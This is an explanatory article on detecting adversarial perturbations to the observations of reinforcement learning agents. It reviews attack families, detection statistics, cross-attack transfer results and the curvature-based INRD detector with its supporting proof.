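# Attack-agnostic detection of adversarial observations in reinforcement learning

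## How small changes to observations mislead a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a robot simulation or a road, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Most current agents choose their actions with a neural network. An adversarial observation is an input to that network that someone has deliberately altered to make the agent choose a worse action. The alteration can be too small for a person to see. Attack-agnostic detectors are meant to flag such inputs while the agent runs. Their designers build and calibrate them without examples from, or knowledge of, any particular attack algorithm.

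Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny, chosen changes to it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained the effect and gave a fast way to compute such changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to agents that play Atari games. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attackers: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. The detectors described here protect against attacks on the observations.

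### The agent, its policy and its return

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy π maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its actions. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards discounted more, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

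Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a popular test case in this field. Huang and colleagues fed their policies the last four screen images in greyscale, each 84 × 84 pixels, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for a total of 28,224 numbers per observation. A single image would not show which way the ball is moving. The game offers six actions, but Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that these have only three distinct effects: moving the paddle up, moving it down, and doing nothing. The agent receives +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, so the undiscounted return of a game runs from −21 to +21.

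Strictly, the state is what the simulator holds in memory, and the images are only an observation of it. Many papers use s for both, which is harmless unless someone tampers with the images, since tampering changes the observation but not the state.

### The world stays as it is

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the observation attack. At each step the environment is in state s. The attacker shows the agent ν(s) instead, the agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), and the environment then moves on from the true s. In Pong, the attack does not change the ball's actual position, but the paddle moves the wrong way. The attacker affects the environment only through the agent's actions. *WMAttack* (2026), which tests agents that have a learned model of their environment, applies the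 same restriction. Its attacker may choose how to alter observations but may not change the game's dynamics, its rewards or the network's weights.

An attacker who could show the agent anything would win trivially, so every study sets a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an observation. The altered observation ν(s) must lie in a permitted set B(s) around the true state s. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies this limit on the grounds that sensor error or a poor state estimate could also cause such local changes. Studies usually measure the change with the maximum norm, as Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues do in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), so no single input may change by more than ε.

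The norm used to limit the changes matters a good deal. Huang and colleagues compared three norms at matched size. Under the maximum norm, every pixel may shift by up to ε. Under the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up all the changes, the attacker can distribute a total change of ε times the number of inputs in any way. At ε = 0.001, that total is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one of their Pong examples under this norm, the best attack added a false ball below the real one.

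They attacked policies for four Atari games, each trained with three different algorithms, and averaged the return over ten runs. In many cases, a maximum-norm budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is stored with the usual 8 bits per pixel, where neighbouring brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. The result is striking evidence of how sensitive the networks are, but weaker evidence that an attack through a camera would work, because the attacker has to change the image after it has been converted to decimal numbers. Knowing the network's weights made the attacks more effective, but perturbations computed on a separately trained policy still did significant damage in most games, especially with larger budgets.

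These results are from 2017. Later training methods have made agents more robust, but not completely so. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reviews the attacks since then and cites evidence from 2023 that even the best robustly trained agents of the time were still vulnerable to observation changes in some directions.

An agent differs from an image classifier in that its mistakes have a future. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the trajectory: a bad action leads to a state from which the next decision is harder. Zhang and colleagues proved a ceiling on the resulting loss in 2020. It equals a constant α times the largest shift in the action probabilities that any permitted observation can cause, with

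α = 2 [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max |R|.

For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, but two discounted returns can differ by at most 200. The guarantee therefore rules out total failure only if an attack changes the policy's action probabilities by less than about one percentage point.

Compounding also makes timing important. When the ball is far from the paddle, a wrong move does no harm. Kos and Song let an attacker alter the picture only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high. This attack altered about 120 frames per game and was very effective, while spreading 125 altered frames evenly through the game did little. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), well-timed attacks on five Atari games reduced reward as much as attacks on every frame did, but altered only a quarter as many frames, which leaves a detector fewer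 to find.

### Why a chosen step does more than a random one

A simple example shows why such small changes suffice. Suppose an observation consists of two numbers, where x₁ is how far the ball is above the paddle and x₂ is how fast it is rising. The policy computes a score g = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the agent moves up with probability σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) and down otherwise. At x = (0.3, −0.1), the score is g = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the agent moves up with probability 62%.

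Suppose an attacker can move the observation by a distance of 0.2. The attacker's loss function is J = −log π(up | x), which is large when the policy gives little probability to "up", the action it currently prefers. The gradient of J points along (−0.6, −0.8), opposite to the weights (3, 4). A step of 0.2 in that direction is (−0.12, −0.16), which changes the observation to (0.18, −0.26). There g = 0.54 − 1.04 = −0.5, so the probability of "up" falls to 38% and the preferred action flips. A step of the same length in a random direction, such as (0.192, −0.056), can instead raise g to 0.85, which makes the agent more likely to choose "up", the right move. The direction (−0.6, −0.8) is this policy's worst-case direction, in which a small step does the most harm.

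In two dimensions, a random step flips the action a third of the time, because any direction within 60 degrees of the worst one is enough. A flip is far less likely when there are many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues note that noise with a mean of zero has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction. The typical effect of a random step shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. Pong has 28,224 inputs, so a typical random step has 1/168 of the effect of a worst-case step of equal length. The flip in the example took half of the worst-case effect, which would require a random step 84 standard deviations from the mean.

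Under the maximum norm, the worst step moves each input by the full allowance ε against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1, that step is (−0.1, −0.1), and the score drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, from 0.5 to −0.2. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the step size that exactly reverses a linear score g as 2|g| divided by that same sum. Here it is 0.143 per input, which takes g from 0.5 to −0.5. The sum grows with the number of inputs. For n inputs with average absolute weight m, the score shifts by εmn, so in Pong a change of ε = 0.001 per pixel shifts the score by 28 times the average absolute weight.

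Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough for the linear explanation to apply, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. How well the explanation applies depends on how strongly the boundary between two decisions curves. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derived bounds on robustness to random and worst-case noise that depend on this curvature. Kos and Song mapped the actions a Pong agent chose as they moved the image along an attack direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. The map showed a patchwork of actions, whereas a linear policy would have produced a single clean border.

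The gap between random and chosen changes shows up in trained agents all the same. In Kos and Song's tests random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly mattered and noise of 0.05 did serious damage, whereas attacks along the gradient succeeded at far smaller sizes, 0.001 and 0.005. (Their noise was never negative, so it also brightened the picture, which may account for part of the harm at 0.05.) Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, made the comparison on simulated walking robots, with the same maximum-norm budget for every attack on a given robot and 50 episodes per entry:

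| Robot | Inputs | Budget ε | Return without attack | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 1336 | 1086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 268 | −872 |

Random noise reduced returns by 23% to 34% for the three robots with few inputs and by about 7% for Ant, which has 111 inputs. This fits the square-root argument but does not establish it, because the comparison covers only four robots with unequal budgets and returns under noise varied widely between episodes.

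### What each attack searches for

The last two columns of the table come from attacks that search for harmful changes in different ways. Attacks that search the same way form a family, and three families appear repeatedly in tests of detectors.

Gradient-sign methods search for the highest loss within a fixed budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of J once and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss, as in the maximum-norm example above. This is the worst step for a linear policy, but only an approximation of it for a network. Iterated versions take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient at each one and clip the result back into the budget. A momentum variant (MI-FGSM) carries part of the earlier direction into the next step, and a Nesterov variant takes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. None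 of these methods benefits from using less than the full budget. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library for testing agents, the first systematic demonstrations against trained policies used FGSM, and iterated methods followed.

Smallest-change methods fix the outcome, a different action, and look for the nearest observation that produces it. For a linear classifier the answer is the distance to the boundary line, the measure of robustness in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). In the two-number example that distance is 0.5/5 = 0.1, half the length of the step that flipped the action. DeepFool treats the boundaries around the current point as flat, moves to the closest and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner method, in the notation of Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*,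 minimises

c · J(s_adv) + ‖s_adv − s‖²,

where J is now a modified loss that is low when the policy takes the action the attacker wants, and c sets how much that counts against distance. The Elastic Net method adds a penalty on the sum of absolute changes, so that fewer pixels change.

An adversary can itself be trained by reinforcement learning. If the agent's policy is fixed, the agent and its environment together form a new Markov decision process, in which the adversary's action is the altered observation and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network on this problem in 2021. Training it requires running the agent many times but needs no gradients from the agent's policy, and the adversary can let the agent take a harmless-looking action now in order to cause a larger loss later. Earlier attacks mostly made the robots fall or stop,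 but this one made HalfCheetah and Ant run backwards, which is why their returns were negative. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, a 2022 method made the approach workable for large inputs such as Atari images by splitting the adversary into one part that chooses which way to mislead the policy and another that computes the altered observation.

A learned adversary can also exploit weaknesses unrelated to neural networks. Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world in which the agent looks up its action in a table, so there is no network and no approximation error. An adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one square made it walk into a trap repeatedly. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a choice between a short, narrow bridge and a long, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but a policy that relies on it is fragile no matter how smoothly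 its network responds to its inputs.

The families of attack differ more in the quantity they optimise than in the optimiser they use. Gradient-sign methods raise the policy's loss and usually stop at the edge of the perturbation budget. Smallest-change methods penalise distance from the original observation and stop just past the decision boundary. Both search locally around one observation, guided by the policy's outputs, and a detector can look for traces of that search. A learned adversary lowers the agent's total return, and the observations it produces need not carry the same traces. Detection rates differ between families, even between gradient-sign and smallest-change methods.

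### Detection as a statistical test

A detector reduces each observation, or each stretch of play, to a number called the detection score, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unattacked observations that it flags, and the true positive rate is the share of attacked observations that it flags.

Calibration, which sets the threshold, requires only clean play. The designer lets the agent run undisturbed, records the score at every step and looks at the spread. With 10,000 recorded scores, a threshold that 100 of them exceed gives a false positive rate of 1%. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen use the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores and raise an alarm when a new score lies more than t standard deviations from the mean. If the scores followed a normal curve, t = 2.58 would give a false positive rate of 1%. Real scores may not follow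 one, so the designer has to choose t from the recorded scores. Measuring the true positive rate requires attacking the agent, and the result holds for the attacks used.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Random guessing gives the diagonal, and a perfect detector's curve passes through the top left corner. People often summarise the curve by the area under it, but a detector with a large area can still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacked scores follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. The area is 0.92, but the detector catches 76% of attacked observations at a false positive rate of 10%, 64% at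 5%, and only 37% at 1%.

A detector needs a very low false positive rate because an agent makes so many decisions. Kos and Song altered 125 frames in a game of Pong, one in every ten, which implies about 1,250 frames per game. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector would raise about 12 false alarms in every game without an attack. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen report their main results at 1% rather than a higher rate for the same reason.

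Scoring a whole stretch of play improves these odds. If an attacker alters 120 of the 1,250 frames and the detector just described catches 37% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, it raises about 55 alarms in the game instead of the usual 12, so counting the alarms is enough to reveal the attack. This estimate is somewhat optimistic. Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms come in bursts and a clean game will sometimes produce far more than 12. The estimate also assumes that the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker who takes it into account can accept doing less damage to keep the scores low.

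## What it means for a detector not to depend on the attack

A detector may be called "attack-agnostic" in three different senses. Its builders may have used no attack examples to design, train or calibrate it. Its score may be calculated without assuming a particular way of finding the harmful change. Or it may catch every attack at the same rate. The first is the easiest to achieve, and it guarantees neither of the others.

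A crude detector for Pong might count isolated bright pixels and raise an alarm when there are more of them than in clean play. Its designer needs no attack examples, but the detector still relies on the assumption that attackers concentrate their changes. With a total change of 28, the ℓ₁ budget from the earlier example, an attacker who turns 28 scattered pixels from black to white triggers the alarm, but one who spreads the same total over all 28,224 pixels, about 0.001 each, does not change the count. The detection rate is nearly 100% for the first attack and falls to the false positive rate for the second.

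A serious detector can work almost perfectly against one attack and fail against another. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested several detectors on photographs, using only attacks that were new to all of them. One detector, EPS-AD, uses a diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.999 against PGD, a standard iterated gradient-sign attack, but 0.151 against Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model to keep the altered picture realistic. The area is the probability that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so EPS-AD rated the Diff-PGD image as less suspicious than the clean one about 85% of the time. This is probably because the attack and the detector rely on the same kind of model of what looks natural. For Atari agents, *Advantage-based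 Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that EPS-AD and a second detector usually flagged more than 70% of observations altered by FGSM but only a small share of those altered by a newer attack.

### Why defenders want independence anyway

A defender has to build the detector before knowing which attack it will face, and a detector fitted to existing attacks may miss later ones. The learned adversaries of 2021, for example, came seven years after FGSM.

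Collecting attack examples can also be dangerous. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* that recording a walking robot under attack means letting the attack flip it over or make it fall, which could damage a physical machine. Their detector learns only from sequences of normal observations.

Their own work shows that the danger is partly avoidable. They also wanted a second network to repair attacked observations, and that network did need attack examples. They computed these offline by altering recordings of normal play, so no robot ever acted on a false observation. This method works for attacks that need only the agent's policy or its estimate of future reward, but not for an adversary that learns by playing against the running agent. Recordings of normal play also lack the unfamiliar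 states that an agent reaches after an attack has changed its actions.

A detector built without attack examples is also easier to maintain, because it needs no retraining when someone publishes a new attack. But the designer sets its threshold from the scores of one policy in one environment, and has to recalibrate it whenever either changes.

### Detectors trained on attack examples

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) measured how much a detector for image classifiers loses by depending on one attack. They froze the weights of a trained classifier and attached a small second network, which takes the output of one of the classifier's inner layers and estimates the probability that the image is adversarial. They used a single attack to make one adversarial copy of each training image, and trained the small network to tell originals from copies.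 They then tested it on other attacks.

The table gives the accuracy of five such detectors on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Half the images in each test set were attacked, so guessing would score 0.50. "Euclidean" and "maximum" refer to the norm used to measure the change.

| Attack used in training | Tested on FGSM | Iterated, maximum | Iterated, Euclidean | DeepFool, Euclidean | DeepFool, maximum |
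|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterated, maximum | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterated, Euclidean | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool, Euclidean | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool, maximum | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The detector trained on FGSM drops from 0.89 on its own attack to 0.61 on the Euclidean DeepFool attack. The loss is worse than it sounds. The clean images are the same in both tests, so the false positive rate is the same too, and the entire drop comes from the attacked half. The true positive rate must therefore be about 56 percentage points lower. (With 500 clean test images, differences of two or three points between cells could be chance.)

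Transfer is also asymmetric. A detector trained on the maximum-norm DeepFool attack scored at least 0.81 on every attack tested, and it did as well on FGSM as the detector trained on FGSM. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, and with a different classifier, Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on DeepFool transferred badly, while those trained on iterated attacks detected DeepFool fairly well. A defender could not have used the results on one dataset to choose the right training attack for the other.

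The size of the change also mattered. Detectors trained on large changes tended to miss small ones of the same kind, while training on small changes usually carried over to large ones. The exception was a detector trained on the smallest iterated Euclidean changes, which did no better than chance. A detector trained on changes three times as large recognised the smallest ones with 78% accuracy, so they were detectable and the first detector's failure came from its training.

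Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. A strong attack here is one that does damage while staying hard to detect. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) also reports that a detector trained on strong attacks did well on weak ones. Strong-to-weak transfer helps a defender only if the next attack is weaker than the one the detector was trained on.

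The attack a detector was trained on does not by itself determine which other attacks it will miss. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) compares two detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner examples. Both scored 0.96 on PGD. On FGSM, the first scored 0.97 and the second 0.55. On JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, the first scored 0.70 and the second 0.94.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that a detector built from a single attack can catch others. They try to keep the detector from learning that attack's particular pattern. They apply FGSM to 1,000 images, record the changes and fit a multivariate normal distribution to them. For each batch of training images, they randomly shift the distribution's mean and covariance, draw noise from it, confine the noise to edges and prominent regions, and add it to half the images. The detector learns to tell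 the two halves apart. The area under its ROC curve was at least 0.986 on each of eight unseen gradient-based attacks, and at least 0.922 on each of five that use generative models, including Diff-PGD. It took about 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 4 for EPS-AD, which matters for an agent that must act several times a second.

Not all of that breadth came from FGSM. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that confines noise to edges, the area for Diff-PGD fell from 0.922 to 0.555. They had added the step because they knew that generative attacks concentrate their changes in fine detail, so the design relied on knowledge of those attacks even though the detector had seen no examples of them. The case for the method rests on the experiments, because the accompanying theory sets too weak a condition. Two noise distributions count as close if some positive number exceeds the distance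 between them, which is true of any two distributions a finite distance apart.

These transfer figures all come from image classifiers and apply to agents only by analogy. For agents, *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports accuracies of 80% and 91% for two learned detectors on a simulated drone. But an attacker can also target the detector itself. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) found that detectors trained on PGD examples detected PGD attacks perfectly but almost completely failed to detect attacks designed to fool both classifier and detector, until retrained on such attacks.

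### Detection or a tougher policy

A detector leaves the policy unchanged. The obvious alternative is robust training, which exposes the agent to attacks during training so that it learns to act well despite them. Researchers turned to detection largely because of the drawbacks of robust training.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025) measured this tradeoff on four simulated robots, with the same perturbation budgets as the earlier table. "Worst attack" is the lowest average return under any of six kinds of disturbance. The last column, calculated from the other four, is the share of episodes the worst attack would have to hit before the robust policy had a higher average return.

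| Robot | Standard, no attack | Robust, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Robust, worst attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2101 | 79 | 1001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 2095 | 336 | 1270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 1412 | −213 | 1079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5381 | 1709 | −3107 | 1648 | 44% |

Without an attack, robust training reduced the return by between a third and nearly three quarters. It raises the average return only if the worst attack hits about half of all episodes or more, which few operators would expect. Even if the average return is lower, an operator may accept a slower robot to prevent a fall that could injure someone.

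The paper's explanation is that both kinds of training improve the policy step by step and stop when no small change helps, even if the policy is still far from the best possible one. Training against the strongest adversary creates many more of these stopping points, where the policy is hard to attack but earns little reward.

Nakanishi and colleagues also note that training an agent and an adversary in alternation doubles the amount of experience needed. On a physical robot, training under attack also risks the falls that Xiong and colleagues describe. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen chose detection because it may be impossible to make a neural network completely robust. They cite evidence that robustly trained policies remain vulnerable to attackers who cannot see their weights and cope less well with unfamiliar situations. Much of this evidence comes from Korkmaz's own earlier papers. *On the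 Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* suggests that enough robustness may even help in unfamiliar situations, so whether robust training hurts there is unsettled.

Defenders of robust training reply that most of these drawbacks come from current methods. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that a policy that is best against every attack may not exist. Theory from 2024 covers the case where the attacker can only make changes that do not alter which action is best. A policy that is optimal without attacks is then also optimal under the worst attack, so in principle robustness does not require giving up performance when there is no attack. How much this helps depends on the task. The condition fails on the narrow bridge from the earlier example, where a small shift in the agent's apparent position changes which way it should steer.

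The methods are improving too. The December 2025 work proposes BARPO, which adjusts the adversary's strength during training so that the agent gets stuck less often. BARPO consistently beat ordinary robust training, with and without attacks, so the table above shows the drawbacks of a method that has already been improved on. Nakanishi and colleagues remove the need for extra experience by deriving the adversary from the agent's estimates of future reward.

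The hardest objection to answer is that a detector does not make the policy itself more robust. If an attack stays below the detection threshold, the policy is as fragile as before, and the HalfCheetah score can still fall from 5048 to −213. A designer can use both defences, but the robust policy then brings back the loss in ordinary performance.

### What each kind of detector still assumes

A detector built without attack examples still has to look for something, and its designer has to guess what an attack will leave behind.

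Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen measure the curvature of the policy's loss around an observation. To justify this, they assume that the attacked observation is a local minimum of the sum of the attacker's loss and the distance from the original observation. They acknowledge that real attacks violate this assumption, since attackers optimise other quantities and may stop early, but they argue that its predictions still match their experiments. Their proof depends on the assumption, though the detector may work without it.

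Other detectors learn what normally happens and flag departures from it. Xiong and colleagues' network reconstructs each observation using earlier ones and raises an alarm when any input differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a supervisory agent that recognises attacked observations because they are unexpected.

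Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, call their detector agnostic to the adversary, and they built it without attack examples. It predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, then compares the policy's response to the prediction with its response to the real input. The earlier frames may also be under attack, but they argue that this does little harm because the attacker designed the changes to fool the policy, which is a different network from the predictor. They also assume that the attacker knows the policy's weights but not that the defence exists. The detector therefore does not depend on the attack algorithm, but it depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

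| What the detector examines | Example | What it assumes about the attacker | Where the assumption is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the policy's loss near the observation | Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen | The search ends at a local optimum close to the original observation | Attacks that stop at the edge of the budget, or that minimise the agent's total return |
| Fit between the observation and the normal course of events | Xiong and colleagues; the supervisory agent in the 2020 survey | The change breaks the expected sequence | Changes no larger than the detector's errors in normal play |
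| Agreement between the policy's responses to the real and the predicted observation | Lin and colleagues | The change fools the policy but not the second model | Changes that mislead both networks |

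## Detecting attacks by the curvature of the policy's loss

Training optimises the policy network's weights over all the observations the agent meets, without favouring any single one. An attack keeps the weights fixed and optimises one observation to make the network choose badly. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen reasoned that the policy's loss should therefore have a different shape around an attacked observation than around a clean one.

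They presented their detector, Identification of Non-Robust Directions (INRD), at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning as the first for deep reinforcement learning, although Lin and colleagues had published one in 2017. INRD's first-order version, FO-INRD, adds random noise to the observation. The second-order version, SO-INRD, which they recommend, measures curvature.

### The cost of an observation

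Both versions start from a cost J, the cross-entropy between the policy and a target distribution τ over the actions:

J(s, τ) = −Σₐ τ(a) log π(a | s).

In image classification, the target is the image's correct label, but an agent's observations aren't labeled with the best action. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing trained policies, describes the usual solution, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017. They assumed that the policy is already optimal and put all of the target's probability on the policy's top action. The loss then reduces to −log π(a₀ | s), where a₀ is the top action at s, the observation being tested.

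The target stays fixed at the policy's top action at s₀ while the detector moves the observation. If that action is "up", the loss at a nearby point is −log π(up | s₀ + η), even if the agent would choose "down" there. In the earlier two-number example, the agent moves up with probability 62%, so the loss is 0.47. At a point where that probability is 53%, the loss is 0.63.

### Tests that add random noise

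Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen built on two tests that probe image classifiers with random noise. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) starts from the conjecture that an attack's change to an image works only at one precise point in input space. If so, adding noise should partly undo the effect of the change and push the classifier back towards the original class.

Their odds test looks for that push. Let y be the class the network chooses and z any other class. The log-odds of z against y are the network's raw score for z minus its raw score for y. The test adds noise to the image many times and averages the change in these log-odds. Because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, it subtracts the average change for that pair on clean images and divides by the standard deviation of those clean changes. It flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any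 z. Suppose the network chooses "down", and noise raises the log-odds of "up" against "down" by 0.30 on average. If the average rise in clean play is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standardised change is 5, which strongly suggests that the network would have chosen "up" before an attack.

Noise rarely restores an attacked image's original class. Roth and colleagues found that the probability of the original class rises faster than that of any other class but never becomes the highest, so they measure a shift in the odds rather than just checking whether the decision changes. They also found that clean images lay slightly closer to a decision boundary than attacked ones, at an average distance of 0.27 against 0.37, so closeness to the boundary does not explain why attacked images stand out.

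Roth and colleagues set the test's thresholds on a held-out mixture of clean and attacked images, so it isn't attack-agnostic under the strict definition, although they call it completely attack-agnostic. The test is also slow because it draws 256 noisy copies for each type and strength of noise and takes a majority vote, but they report that one well-chosen type of noise and fewer copies work nearly as well.

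*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) combines a noise test with a gradient test. The noise test adds noise to the image and sums the changes in all the class probabilities. The gradient test runs a gradient-based attack on the image and counts the steps it takes to change the label. Noise has little effect on a clean image's probabilities, but the attack changes its label within a few steps. Yu and colleagues argue that an attacked image can hardly have both properties, because making it resist noise means moving it away from the decision boundary, which increases the number of steps needed to change its label.

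FO-INRD is a simpler noise test for agents. It draws one sample of normally distributed noise η and computes

K(s₀, η) = J(s₀ + η) − J(s₀).

The designer sets the threshold for K from clean play, as described earlier.

If the loss were linear around each observation, K would average zero for clean and attacked observations alike, and only its spread could differ. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that the averages differed substantially, so curvature must matter. When each input receives noise of standard deviation σ, curvature shifts the average of K by ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions. The slope adds a random fluctuation with standard deviation σ‖∇J‖, where ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient. If σ is 0.01, the gradient has length 1 and the eigenvalues sum to −100, the shift is −0.005 and the fluctuation has standard deviation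 0.01, so a single draw is weak evidence about the curvature.

Random noise also spreads the curvature measurement over every direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input for small colour pictures, and found that only a few were large (*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, 2018). A random step therefore mostly misses the directions in which the loss curves sharply.

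### Subtracting what the gradient predicts

SO-INRD deals with both problems. It subtracts the slope's contribution and takes a chosen step instead of a random one. Its score is

L(s₀, η) = J(s₀ + η) − [J(s₀) + ∇J(s₀)·η].

The bracketed term is the value of J that the gradient predicts after the step. If J is linear in the observation, the prediction is exact and the score is zero. Otherwise, for a small step η, the score is approximately ½ηᵀHη, where H is the Hessian of J with respect to the observation. A negative score means that J ended up lower than predicted.

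Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen would ideally measure the most negative eigenvalue of H, but they rejected this as too much computation for every frame. The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of inputs, about 800 million for a Pong observation. This overstates the difficulty, because eigenvalues can be found without computing the full matrix. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply H by a vector without writing H down, by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) finds the largest eigenvalues of a Hessian over input pixels from such products alone. But each product takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a reliable eigenvalue may require dozens of products, which is slow for use during play.

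The detector takes a single step instead:

η = ε · sign(∇J) / ‖∇J‖.

Every input moves by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the cost. Here ε is a constant that the designer chooses, not the attacker's budget. The complete procedure for each observation is short:

1. Run the policy on the observation, note its top action and compute J.
2. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the observation.
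3. Form η, run the policy on s₀ + η and compute the cost of the same action there.
4. Compute L and raise an alarm if it lies more than t standard deviations from its mean in clean play.

The detector requires no training and computes only one gradient and two policy evaluations, one of which the agent needs anyway to choose its action.

For the two-number policy at x = (0.3, −0.1), the gradient of J is (−1.13, −1.51), with length 1.89. With ε = 0.1, each input moves by −0.053, and the gradient predicts that the cost will rise by 0.140. The cost actually rises by 0.157, from 0.474 to 0.631, so the score is the difference, 0.017.

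The attack in the earlier example moved this observation to (0.18, −0.26), where the agent prefers "down" with probability 62%. By symmetry the score there is also 0.017, so the detector cannot tell the two observations apart. SO-INRD can detect an attack only if the policy curves differently around clean and attacked observations. It is unclear how much real policies curve. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Korkmaz's own 2022 work with revealing an "approximately linear structure" in trained policies.

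### The proof, and what it leaves to observation

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's proof rests on the assumption described earlier, that an attacked observation is a local minimum of

f(s) = J(s, τ) + D(s),

where τ now favours the action that the attacker wants and D measures the distance from the original observation. Once the attack has succeeded, that action is the policy's top action, so the attacker and the detector are using the same J.

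Proposition 3.4 in their paper states that if s* is a local minimum of f and no eigenvalue of D's Hessian exceeds c, then the smallest eigenvalue of J's Hessian at s* is at least −c.

For the proof, let v be the unit vector along which J curves most negatively, and call that curvature λ. At a local minimum f cannot curve downwards in any direction, so its curvature along v is at least zero. This curvature is the sum of J's, which is λ, and D's, which is at most c. Hence

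0 ≤ λ + c, and so λ ≥ −c.

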